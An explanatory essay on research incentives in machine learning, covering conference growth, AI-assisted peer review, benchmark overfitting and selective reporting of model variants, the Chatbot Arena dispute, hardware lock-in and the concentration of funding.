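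People who dislike counting papers can find it hard to stop. 侯 (2026) reports in *一份“慢科研”倡议和一群慢不下来的本科生* on a Chinese "slow research" initiative that asks university teachers not to select graduate students by their number of papers. Han Xiaoguang, an associate professor in Shenzhen, had not expected opinion to turn so sharply against it within a month. If other admissions committees keep counting papers, a student who slows down is the only one who loses out.

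The number of conference submissions has grown enormously. ICLR received 67 in 2013 and 1,013 for 2018, according to Paper Copilot's *iclr statistics*. For 2026, it received 19,525 valid submissions and accepted 27 per cent of them (ICLR, 2026). Unofficial figures passed on by Hiemstra (2026) put the total for 2027 at 56,000 to 60,000, more than in all earlier years combined. NeurIPS submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). ICML had 24,661 in 2026, according to Voss's *ICML 2026 Tightens Rules After LLM Policy Fails* (2026).

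Much of this growth comes from people entering the field, so it is not in itself evidence of selection for output. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) notes that the nearly 29,000 papers submitted to the 2026 AAAI conference had 75,000 different authors. But growth can strengthen such selection by making peer review less reliable. The NeurIPS chairs had to recruit more first-time area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, and found that some reviewers raised their scores just to end a discussion with the authors.

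When reviewing is unreliable, researchers gain by submitting more papers, since each one is another chance of acceptance. About a fifth of submissions to ICLR 2026 had no author qualified to review for the conference. Among papers that went to full review, these were accepted at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee. So reviewing filters papers to some extent, but a team whose papers are accepted half as often still gets more of them accepted if it submits more than twice as many.

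### AI-written papers and reviews

AI tools make it much easier to submit more papers. The ICLR chairs describe "paper-shaped objects" whose authors may be unable to understand or verify the main claims. Checking submissions still takes a lot of work. ICLR ran an automated search for invented references in its 2026 submissions, and at least three people then examined each flagged paper. The organisers rejected every paper confirmed to contain an invented reference. For its 2026 position papers, which argue for a view, NeurIPS (2026) required authors to write substantially all of the text themselves.

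Reviewers use AI too. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) describes an experiment at ICML 2026 that randomly assigned reviewers either to a ban on language models or to a policy that allowed limited help. The policies made almost no difference to scores or decisions. But 22.5 per cent of survey respondents under the ban said they had used language models anyway, so the result does not show that AI assistance is harmless. Among respondents allowed limited help, 36.5 per cent admitted to at least one forbidden use. Only 1,486 of more than 17,000 reviewers answered the survey, so the true rates could be quite different.

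Having AI models do all the reviewing would not remove luck. Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, describes a University of Auckland study in which AI models repeatedly reviewed ICLR papers. The most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score in all ten runs for only 56.5 per cent of papers. This is a strict standard, since one different score in ten counts as a failure. Human reviewers are inconsistent too, and Smaldino and colleagues cite many studies that found low agreement between them. ICLR at least makes its reviews public, and ICLR (2025) argues that this lets outsiders find problems that are visible only at scale.

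AI can also make careful work easier. *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that gives authors private feedback before they submit. At ICML, 35.4 per cent of responding authors with theoretical results said it had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix, and 31 per cent of those with experimental results said they ran new experiments because of it. These figures are self-reported and come from an announcement written partly by Google staff, but they suggest that some papers became more rigorous. According to the 2016 model, though, easier checking would not be enough. Even if effort took no time, a minimum-effort laboratory would publish more than five times as much as a careful one, because it would report more false positives.

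Conferences are trying to change what they reward. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* encourages in-depth analysis of the limitations of existing methods, and Voss reports that reviewers there now judge novelty by the type of contribution, which allows for negative results. If the 2019 model is right, these changes won't improve research practice unless hiring committees value such papers about as highly as papers on new methods.

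ICLR has limited submissions more directly. For 2027, each person may submit at most 20 papers, and only one of them may have no author who is qualified to review. ICLR rejects any excess papers at random. The 20-paper limit affects few people, since fewer than 0.2 per cent of authors submitted more than that the year before. The chairs worry that qualified reviewers will help others avoid the other limit by adding their names to papers they did not work on. If the unofficial count is right, submissions nearly tripled despite the limits. An accepted paper is still worth as much to a hiring committee as it was before, so the increase does not show that researchers would ignore a change in rewards.

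## Benchmarks and leaderboards

In machine learning, reviewers and employers usually compare methods by their benchmark scores. Most benchmarks go through the same cycle. Someone publishes a collection of examples, some for training and some for testing. Research groups try many methods on it, publish the ones that score well and copy whatever raised other groups' scores. Eventually the best scores get so close to the maximum that they no longer separate good methods from better ones, and researchers move on to a harder benchmark.

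A benchmark can stay in use for years. In his essay *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems) notes that ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, supported progress in image recognition for nearly a decade. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. Technology executives now quote their models' scores on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, to shareholders. The EU's AI Act also gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks, as Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*

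Methods that score well on a benchmark attract more imitators, which is a form of selection. People also modify the methods they copy to try to score higher, which is a form of guided variation. Both processes favor higher scores, but whether they also improve ability depends on how closely the score tracks it.

Researchers may compete on scores they don't trust. *The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026) reports interviews with eight computer science researchers about leaderboards, the public rankings of models by score. All eight were sceptical of the rankings but still used them as a rough guide. The three who worked on language processing said that reviewers expect comparisons with the top-scoring models, pressure that none of the other five reported. These three researchers' accounts are the kind of evidence the intention test requires, but the sample is small, and one of the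 three described looking for problems that leaderboards cover badly instead of competing on saturated ones.

### Three ways a score can outrun ability

The simplest problem with benchmarks is leakage, which happens when the test questions or close copies of them are in a model's training data. The model can then score well by reproducing the answers. Language models train on huge collections of web pages, so outsiders usually can't tell what a model was trained on.

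Repeated tuning can inflate a score even if nobody has seen the answers, because every score reveals a little about them. On a test of yes-or-no questions, someone could submit many sets of random answers, keep those that scored above half, and then submit their majority answer to each question. This final score would rise with the number of random sets, even though the person never read the questions. Researchers who repeatedly adjust a method after checking its test score are doing a milder version of this.

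A company can also test many variants of a model and report only the best score. Suppose it has 27 variants, each of which would get 70 per cent of all possible questions right, and tests each on its own random sample of 1,000. The standard error, or typical chance variation in one score, is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 1,000), about 1.45 percentage points. The highest of 27 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest score should be about 72.9 per cent, even though all the variants are equally good. The expected gain is 0.6 standard errors with two variants, 1.5 with ten and 2.5 with a hundred, so most of it comes from the first few attempts.

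In practice, variants of a model usually answer the same questions and make many of the same mistakes, so luck separates their scores less and picking the highest score inflates the result less. If each pair of scores has correlation ρ, the expected bonus shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, estimated this correlation for five variants of a small language model. It was 0.46 when they assumed the test was redrawn one question at a time, and 0.92 when they assumed one of its two parts was redrawn by whole subjects. With these correlations, the 2.9-point bonus in the example above would fall to about 2.1 or 0.8 points, respectively.

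Variants may also differ in ability, in which case part of the winner's lead is real. If their true scores vary as much as the random error does, the highest-scoring of 27 variants should lead the average by about 2.8 standard errors and keep half of that lead on a new test.

Even a small bonus can change the ranking when models' scores are close. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their average score on six benchmarks. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors. In 391 pairs, the lead was too small to rule out ordinary sampling error, even assuming that the higher-ranked model's developer had tested only one variant.

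### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

The 27 variants in the example come from a real case. On Chatbot Arena, a website created in 2023, users enter a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores that account for each opponent's strength. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It found that Meta had tested 27 private variants there in the run-up to releasing Llama 4, while Google had tested ten and academic laboratories none. Developers did not have to publish the scores of the variants they rejected.

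To find out how much this could help, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four models in between. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The researchers also ran simulations, but they describe the results inconsistently. In one passage, ten variants add about 100 points, and in another, 20 variants add about 50.

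LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the size of the simulated gain resulted from an arbitrary choice of how much the variants' scores vary. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new users vote. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation confused luck with real differences between variants, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job.

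The operators are right about the simulation. They also object that the difference between the two identical copies was only noise, because their margins of error overlapped, but a developer exploits that noise by reporting the best of many scores. The margins were about 20 points either way. If these are 95 per cent intervals, the standard error was about 10 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would gain about 20. That is nearly twice LMArena's estimate and far less than 100. The gain would shrink slowly with more votes, because halving the standard error takes four times as many.

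New votes can correct for luck, but not for a mismatch between the model on the leaderboard and the one released to the public. Sadeghi and colleagues recount that Meta submitted an experimental version of Llama 4, tuned for chat, that differed substantially from the released model.

The other complaint was that data is shared unevenly. Developers can collect the prompts that users send to their models, and Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2 per cent of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4 per cent, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 per cent. One cause is that the site shows some companies' models far more often. On their busiest days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34 per cent of contests, compared with 3.3 per cent for the start-up Reka. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience, and that any developer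 may test as many private variants as the site has capacity for.

Arena prompts are useful for training because users repeat some of them. Of the prompts that Singh and colleagues received in December 2024, 7.3 per cent appeared again word for word in January. They trained three versions of a model that differed only in the share of Arena data in the final training stage. They tested these versions against a rival on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena prompts on which another AI model judges the answers. The version trained without Arena data won on 23.5 per cent of the prompts, the version with 30 per cent Arena data won on 42.7 per cent, and the version with 70 per cent won on 49.9 per cent. Adding Arena data did not improve the model's MMLU score.

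LMArena objects that ArenaHard does not represent Chatbot Arena because it has no human voters. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6 per cent correlation between the two, but a correlation among ordinary models may not hold for models trained on Arena data, which is the problem Goodhart's law describes. The gain may still be a real improvement even though the MMLU score stayed flat, because a model can get better at answering the kinds of questions Arena users ask without learning more facts.

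Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its product.

### What happened when researchers rebuilt old tests

If a decade of competition on one test set mainly produced tricks specific to that set, the best models should do badly on new images of the same kind. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10. They took images from the original sources, followed the original instructions for selecting and labelling them, and ran models from the previous decade on the new sets.

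Every model's accuracy fell, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet drop was equivalent to about five years of progress. But the models stayed in almost the same order. The best ImageNet model dropped from first to third and the fourth-best rose to first, though their new scores were the same to one decimal place.

Recht and colleagues considered three explanations for the drop. Chance could not account for it, because with 10,000 new ImageNet images the margin of error was only about one point. Repeated tuning was a more serious possibility, but it should have made later models lose the most, since they had benefited from more years of tuning, and they actually lost the least. Each extra point on the original test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test. The remaining explanation was small differences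 between the old and new images. When the researchers used only the easiest of their candidate images, the models scored almost exactly as they had on the original ImageNet test.

This argument assumes that later models had been tuned more. If all the models had overfitted equally, their scores would have fallen but their ranking would have stayed the same. Either way, the models that scored highest on the old images also scored highest on the new ones, so the competition produced real improvement. The scores were much less reliable than the ranking, since small decisions about which images to include changed them by more than ten points.

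*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) found a pattern similar to ImageNet's in more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle. Participants could check their progress against one hidden test set throughout a competition, but a second set, used only once, decided the winners. Comparing the rankings on the two sets showed little evidence of substantial overfitting.

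### Why rankings can survive reuse

These results were surprising because theory allows much worse. On an ordinary leaderboard, the error from repeated tuning can grow with the square root of the number of submissions, as it does for the person who combines random answers. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposed a leaderboard that limits this error by announcing a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeating the previous best. Participants then learn nothing from small fluctuations. If the margin is one percentage point, each participant can receive at most about a hundred new scores, however often they submit.

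With k submissions and n test examples, the Ladder's error is at most of the order of

(log k ÷ n)^(1/3)

If the number of submissions rises from 100 to 10,000, the square root of k grows tenfold, but this bound grows by only about 26 per cent. In Blum and Hardt's simulated attack, scores on an ordinary leaderboard quickly became misleading, while the Ladder's stayed close to the true values. On submissions from a real Kaggle competition, the two leaderboards were nearly the same because participants had overfitted little.

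Research communities may unintentionally behave a little like the Ladder. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) cites an argument by Blum and Hardt that overfitting is more limited when people only check whether they have beaten the previous best. Similarity between models also helps, because testing a thousand models that make mostly the same mistakes reveals much less about the test set's answers than testing a thousand unrelated ones. The copying that makes the field converge may therefore also reduce overfitting to its test sets.

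### Whether this holds for language models

There are good reasons to doubt it. ImageNet researchers mostly trained their models on the same images, but language model developers choose their own training data. A weaker model can therefore score higher because it was trained more on the task, even if the test questions were not in its training data. Hardt adds that many rankings now combine scores from several tasks, which can make them unstable. In some popular benchmarks, adding weak models changes the order of the strongest.

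The evidence so far is mixed. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that accuracy varied when benchmark questions were reworded, but the models' ranking stayed largely the same, much as in the ImageNet study. However, rewording is a mild change, and a model with more practice at a task would probably keep its advantage.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, tried to remove that advantage by giving every model some practice before the test. They first trained each model on one question with its correct answer, then on the test questions without the answers, rewarding it whenever its answer matched the one it gave most often. Models had ranked very differently on two mathematics tests before this training, and the two rankings agreed much better afterwards.

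The practice also made other developers' fine-tuning look less effective. Fine-tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model had reported scores averaging 27 points above the original model's. Once all the models had received this practice, the gap almost disappeared. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning really came from familiarity with the task. However, the practice is itself a form of fine-tuning, so it may have taught the original model something instead of just revealing what it could already do. Models trained on answers from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 did stay ahead after the practice.

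### When a private test measures something else

Keeping test questions secret makes leakage much less likely. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to examine what else private tests might change. The simulation includes model providers, evaluators, consumers, regulators, funders and the media. Consumers rely partly on scores when they choose a model, and funders give more money to providers with high scores, who can then spend more on development. In some runs, all the actors follow fixed rules, while in others, language models play the providers, funders and regulator.

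Each simulated provider has its own level of ability in reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and acting as an agent. A benchmark score is a weighted average of these abilities, plus noise. User satisfaction is also a weighted average of them, but the weights reflect what users need. For each of 13 benchmarks, Dave and colleagues compared the published score with the satisfaction of the users whose needs best matched what the benchmark measured.

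When language models made the decisions, switching from public to private tests narrowed the gap on ten benchmarks and widened it on three: instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. It widened because the private versions measured a different mix of skills. The public clinical test depended mostly on knowledge, but the private version gave more weight to reasoning, which providers were better at because the benchmarks as a whole rewarded it. For example, a hypothetical provider with an ability of 0.4 in knowledge and 0.6 in reasoning would score 0.47 on a test that is 65 per cent knowledge and 35 per cent reasoning, and 0.50 on one split evenly. Its score would rise without any change in the model users get.

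The result depends heavily on the assumption that private tests have different weights from public ones. When Dave and colleagues gave both the same weights, no benchmark's gap widened consistently. With a different set of initial benchmarks, the gaps for clinical and legal reasoning never widened in runs with fixed rules. Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, and it doesn't show that any real private test has this flaw. It does give evaluators a possible flaw to check for before they replace a public test with a private one.

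### Real ability and inflated scores

Competition on benchmarks produces both real improvements and inflated scores, and the Price equation helps to explain how they can coexist. Suppose a company picks the luckiest of 27 equally good variants and builds its next model on it. If the trait is the measured score, the selection term is about +2 standard errors. The next model does not inherit the luck, so its score on a new test should fall back by the same amount, and the transmission term cancels the gain. If the chosen variant really was better, its successor can inherit that advantage, so real improvements can accumulate over many rounds of copying even when individual scores are inflated. Leaked data and settings that suit only one test can also pass from model to model, but they lose much of their value once researchers move to a new benchmark.

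For image recognition, the rebuilt tests are strong evidence that most of the competition's gains were real. For language models, Wang and Heckel's results suggest that familiarity explains a larger share of the gains. In both cases, a large lead is better evidence of ability than a small one, and the ranking of models is more trustworthy than their scores. The direction of research also seems to pass the reward test, since researchers turn to new problems when a new benchmark replaces a saturated one.

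Fresh test data is the best-supported of the possible fixes. It let Recht and colleagues measure how far scores had been overstated, and Kaggle uses it to choose winners. Its main drawback is that new questions may be harder or easier than the old ones. The Ladder has a mathematical guarantee and did well against a simulated attack, but it made little difference in the one real competition where Blum and Hardt tried it. Giving all models the same practice made rankings more consistent in Wang and Heckel's tests. But it requires training each model, so outsiders cannot do it with frontier companies' closed models unless the companies cooperate.

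Rules against selective reporting are statistically sound but have little track record. Singh and colleagues would require developers to publish every score and would limit each developer to about three private variants at a time. LMArena instead planned to label a score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in, but only for developers that had tested more than ten variants in parallel. This rule would have covered Meta, which tested 27, but not Google, which tested ten. Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboards ask how many variants a developer tested and publish how much that number weakens the developer's claim to a lead. They also want a record showing that the developer chose its candidates before seeing any scores, because knowing the number isn't enough to tell whether the developer used early results to design later variants.

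## Money, chips and the narrowing of research

A benchmark can only rank methods that somebody has already built, and building a method takes money, computing power and people's time. If an idea goes without these for long enough, researchers may abandon it before anyone learns how good it was.

### Neural networks before and after graphics chips

In *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Her main example is the deep neural network, which learns by adjusting the connections between many layers of simple units. By 1989 researchers had most of the parts they needed, including backpropagation, a procedure for working out how to adjust each connection, but most of the field took more than two decades to accept the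 approach.

Hooker largely blames the computers of the time. Training a neural network is mainly a matter of multiplying large tables of numbers. Ordinary processors work through instructions in sequence and fetch data through a single channel, which made networks with many layers impractical. Engineers built specialised AI machines in the 1980s, but mostly for Lisp and Prolog, the programming languages of symbolic AI. Symbolic AI, in which programs reason with hand-written rules, dominated the field at the time.

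Graphics chips (GPUs), developed for video games and films, do many simple calculations at once. In the 2000s researchers began to train neural networks on them. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

This is good evidence that unsuitable hardware can delay an idea for decades, but not that it can stop a good idea permanently, since neural networks eventually succeeded. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

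The same thing could be happening now. Around 2020, developing a new chip typically took two to three years and cost $30 million to $80 million, and the investment paid off only if the chip was used for more than three years. Chip makers therefore build for methods that already have paying users. Hooker's example is the capsule network, a design for image recognition. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on GPUs and other AI chips, because engineers have tuned those for multiplying tables of numbers. This puts capsule networks at a disadvantage, but it doesn't prove that they would otherwise have beaten rival designs.

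*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises a similar concern about text diffusion models, which refine a whole passage in steps instead of writing it word by word. But *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can also shape hardware by writing algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, which helps to create a market for those chips.

### How a small lead becomes permanent

Methods and chips that improve each other are an example of increasing returns, meaning that a technology becomes more useful to the next adopter as more people adopt it. *Path Dependence* describes the same effect in railways, where a track gauge is worth more to a railway if more of the connecting lines use it.

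The economist Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, analysed what happens when two such technologies, A and B, compete. Adopters arrive one at a time, take whichever technology pays more at that moment and keep it. There are two types of adopter, R and S, equally common and arriving in random order:

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | a_R + r·n_A | b_R + r·n_B |
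| Type S | a_S + s·n_A | b_S + s·n_B |

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier adopters of A and B, and r and s measure how much each earlier adopter adds to the payoff for R and S adopters. R adopters start out preferring A (a_R > b_R), and S adopters start out preferring B (b_S > a_S). But an R adopter will choose B once B's lead exceeds (a_R − b_R)/r, and an S adopter will choose A once A's lead exceeds (b_S − a_S)/s. From then on everybody picks the leader and its lead keeps growing, which Arthur calls lock-in.

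Suppose that the preferred technology pays 10 at first and the other pays 5, and that each earlier adopter adds 2. One possible run goes like this:

| Adopter | Type | Payoff from A | Payoff from B | Choice | Total A–B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | 10 | 5 | A | 1–0 |
| 2 | S | 7 | 10 | B | 1–1 |
| 3 | R | 12 | 7 | A | 2–1 |
| 4 | R | 14 | 7 | A | 3–1 |
| 5 | S | 11 | 12 | B | 3–2 |
| 6 | R | 16 | 9 | A | 4–2 |
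| 7 | R | 18 | 9 | A | 5–2 |
| 8 | S | 15 | 14 | A | 6–2 |

The first seven adopters follow their own preference. A then leads by three, so the eighth, an S adopter, chooses A despite preferring the alternative. Each later S adopter has a stronger reason to choose A than the one before.

The order of arrival can decide the outcome by itself. Three R adopters followed by three S adopters would all choose A, while the same six people in reverse order would all choose B. With these numbers each technology wins half the time, and one of them gets far enough ahead after nine adopters on average. In general, A's chance of winning is roughly

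s(a_R − b_R) ÷ [s(a_R − b_R) + r(b_S − a_S)]

so a technology does better if the people who prefer it are harder to win over.

A and B are symmetric here, so the market does equally well with either. But suppose all adopters are alike, A is worth 10 at first and gains 1 with each adoption, and B is worth 5 at first and gains 2. Every adopter chooses A, and is right to, given what is on offer at the time. Yet after six adoptions B would have been worth 17, while A is worth 16.

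Lock-in is not inevitable. If a technology becomes less attractive as more people use it, as hydroelectric power does when the good dam sites run out, it and its competitor share the market whatever the order of arrival. They can also share it if the gains from adoption eventually level off.

Arthur's model is a simple case of path dependence, in which early and partly accidental choices make later alternatives harder to adopt. Under path dependence, success is poor evidence that a technology was better to begin with, because it can become superior as a result of winning. Petrol cars gained their decisive lead over steam cars between 1896 and 1898. Nobody knows how good steam cars would be after a century of the same investment, but a 1970 NASA study concluded that a steam engine could by then match a petrol engine's weight and fuel cost.

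### How measurable progress became the goal

Funders have changed what earns a reward in AI research, whereas Arthur's adopters take the payoffs as given. Koch and Peterson trace this history in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), using 45 interviews, archives and 90,000 papers. From the 1960s, DARPA, the US military's research agency, gave a few leading groups millions of dollars a year with few conditions. Its managers often could not judge the work, and rival schools had no agreed way to settle their disputes. Funding collapsed in the late 1980s after many projects failed to deliver what their leaders had promised.

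In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed a competition in which teams would transcribe recordings they had not heard before. The most accurate team would win the grant, and all would have to share their methods. In the first contest, in 1987, a statistical model from the company BBN narrowly beat a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University. Linguists had dismissed statistical models as "dumb engineering". A year later, with five more teams taking part, the statistical model beat the rule-based system decisively.

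Benchmarks then spread to other parts of AI. In 2012 the neural network AlexNet won the ImageNet competition with an error rate more than ten percentage points below its nearest rival's. According to Koch and Peterson, its design was nearly identical to that of a 1989 network. The main difference was size. AlexNet had about 60 million adjustable numbers instead of 10,000, which GPUs and a large set of labelled images made possible. Rival methods could not make such good use of the GPUs or the data.

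A benchmark that measures only accuracy does not reward models for using less data or electricity, or for being easier to understand. This favours scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more computing power. Scaling is also less risky. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that with more data and computation "at least you are guaranteed" an improvement, whereas nobody can predict an intellectual breakthrough.

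Papers on deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, surged from 2013, while the number on other approaches stayed roughly level, so those approaches lost share without researchers having to abandon them. We can't tell from paper counts whether researchers were following the rewards or simply using what worked. Benchmarking can't fully explain the shift, because for some 25 years it coexisted with several competing families of methods. Stronger evidence that rewards matter comes from the 1980s, when DARPA changed its rules and the field changed direction, though cheaper computers and the failures of symbolic AI were pushing it the same way.

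### Ideas that need time

Selection can only work on the variety that exists. In biology, exaptation is the use of a trait for something other than the function it evolved for, as when jaw bones in the ancestors of early mammals became part of the ear. *Position* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) argues that research depends on the same process, and that an idea has to survive until someone finds a later use for it. When publication and funding depend on one rule, ideas that do badly by that rule may not last long enough.

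Attention, now the core of most language models, came out of work on machine translation, which computational linguists had studied for decades with their own conferences and standards. DeepMind later adapted attention to predict the shapes of proteins, work that won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Someone trying to improve results on a protein structure benchmark would have had no reason to fund linguists. Neural network research survived the 1990s and 2000s because a few researchers continued it while most of the field preferred other methods.

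Lotfi and colleagues expect the loss to be greatest in research on making AI safe and understandable, where people have not agreed on what to measure. Optimising for an early, inadequate measure could crowd out work that would have produced a better one.

All of their examples are ideas that survived, as they acknowledge, and lost ideas leave no record. They compare the problem to conservation, where people protect species without knowing which will matter. The comparison supports keeping some variety, but it doesn't help decide how much to spend or which unpopular ideas to keep. The survival of neural networks also suggests that a field can preserve an idea without much official support, at least when testing it is cheap.

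### Who can afford to test an idea

Testing an idea at the frontier is no longer cheap. Eastwood's *Study* summarises a 2023 paper in *Science* by Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson on companies' growing share of AI research. About 70 per cent of people with PhDs in AI took jobs in industry, up from 20 per cent two decades earlier. Companies' models were on average 29 times larger than universities', and 96 per cent of the largest models came from companies.

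Model building is still concentrated in companies. Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), lists 95 notable models from 2025. Companies produced 87 of them, and universities working alone produced one. The exact counts are uncertain because *Research and Development*, a web version of the chapter these figures come from, gives higher totals for the United States and China. The supply of computing power is also concentrated. Nvidia's chips provide more than 60 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost every leading AI chip.

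Universities still produce most AI publications, with 68 per cent of the total in 2024 compared with 11.5 per cent from companies. Companies contributed six of that year's 100 most-cited papers, down from 19 in 2022. One reason may be that companies now disclose less about their work, since developers released 80 of the 95 notable models without their training code. Where researchers go to work may also be changing. Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), a summary of the Stanford survey, says that the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose by 22 per cent between 2022 and 2024, and that the new PhDs went into academia.

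Academics can therefore choose their own topics, but few can find out whether a new idea works at the scale of a frontier model. Whether the range of topics has narrowed depends on how one measures it. Lotfi and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Klinger and colleagues that found that the variety of themes in AI research had stagnated and that work involving companies was less varied but more influential. They also cite Hao and colleagues' 2026 analysis of 41 million papers, but that addresses the separate question of how AI tools narrow the subjects scientists study.

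Researchers still publish many papers on less fashionable approaches. Stanford HAI counts about 20,600 papers on knowledge-based systems and 17,500 on evolutionary computation in 2024, although one paper can have several labels. The narrowing looks much more severe among the best-funded models.

### Investment and self-fulfilling expectations

Corporate investment in AI, including acquisitions and share offerings, reached $582 billion in 2025, more than twice the total for 2024, according to Stanford HAI. Private investment made up $345 billion of that, with 28 deals above $1 billion. OpenAI spent about $16 billion on computing that year and Anthropic about $7 billion.

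Companies have committed even more for later years. Google plans to spend $40 billion on data centres and AI infrastructure in Texas by the end of 2027. OpenAI has agreed to buy $300 billion of cloud computing from Oracle over five years from 2027. That averages $60 billion a year, while OpenAI's annualised revenue in early 2026 was about $25 billion. Such a contract makes sense only if both companies expect AI to bring in far more money than it does now.

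Such expectations can help fulfill themselves. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, notes that rational expectations about other people's choices can make lock-in worse. Suppose ten adopters have the payoffs from the earlier example, except that each payoff depends on how many of the other nine eventually choose the same technology. An S adopter who expects all nine to choose A would get 5 + 18 = 23 from A and only 10 from B. If all ten expect the same technology to win, whether A or B, they all choose it and turn out to be right.

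Investors who expect scaling to work pay for chips, data centres and engineers. This produces larger, better models, chip makers design their next products around them, and the results justify the investment. An alternative that nobody funds produces no results, so the decision not to fund it looks right too.

But expectations and money are not enough to make a technology work. In the 1980s symbolic AI had most of the specialised machines, a billion-dollar DARPA computing programme and a wave of commercial investment in expert systems, which draw conclusions from stored facts and rules. These systems did well on narrow tasks but failed on more ambitious ones, because people had to enter every piece of knowledge by hand. The investment then dried up.

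### Lock-in or merit

The simplest explanation for the success of scaling is that it works better, and the failure of symbolic AI fits that explanation. The computer scientist Richard Sutton made this argument in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", pointing out that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, general methods that exploit growing computing power had eventually beaten methods built around human knowledge of the subject. Because computing keeps getting cheaper, the advantage of built-in knowledge tends to be temporary.

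Events since then have mostly supported Sutton. Hooker questioned in 2020 whether companies could sustain the race for larger models, citing an estimate that training GPT-3 had cost more than $12 million. In 2025 OpenAI spent more than a thousand times that amount on computing overall, and its models had become far more capable.

But Sutton's argument relies on computing becoming cheaper, and Hooker argues that some kinds of computation become cheaper much faster than others. The method that works best on GPUs may be worse than one engineers could have developed for different chips. Convergence on similar methods doesn't prove that chips narrowed the research, because researchers would also converge if only a few methods worked well.

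A fair test would give a rival method comparable funding, years of tuning and chips designed for it. If the leading method still performed better, that would be good evidence of its merit. If the rival improved faster for each dollar spent and caught up, lock-in would be the better explanation. Researchers could also check whether groups that started with different hardware and did not copy one another arrived at the same design. Such experiments are expensive, and the companies best able to pay for them have already invested heavily in the current approach.

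Recent gains in efficiency test the part of Sutton's claim about how much size matters. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model with about 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4, achieves comparable results on several benchmarks, and credits careful selection and cleaning of the training data. "Comparable" is generous, since Stanford HAI gives scores on a 2025 mathematics competition of 78.1 per cent for OLMo 3 and 92.7 for Grok 4, which means OLMo 3 got three times as many answers wrong. Benchmark scores can also be inflated, but the result shows that a much smaller model can get fairly close on at least some tasks. OLMo is also a transformer, the attention-based kind of neural network behind most language models, so the result is not evidence against lock-in to that design.

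Designs that move away from the transformer are a more direct test. The computation in standard attention grows with the square of a text's length, so doubling the text quadruples it, while in older recurrent networks the computation only doubles. Developers thus have a strong reason to look for alternatives. Some designs in Raschka's gallery mix attention with other kinds of layer, though almost all keep some self-attention. Developers can evidently replace parts of the design when this saves money. But lock-in could produce the same pattern, since mixed designs keep many of the parts that existing chips and software handle well.

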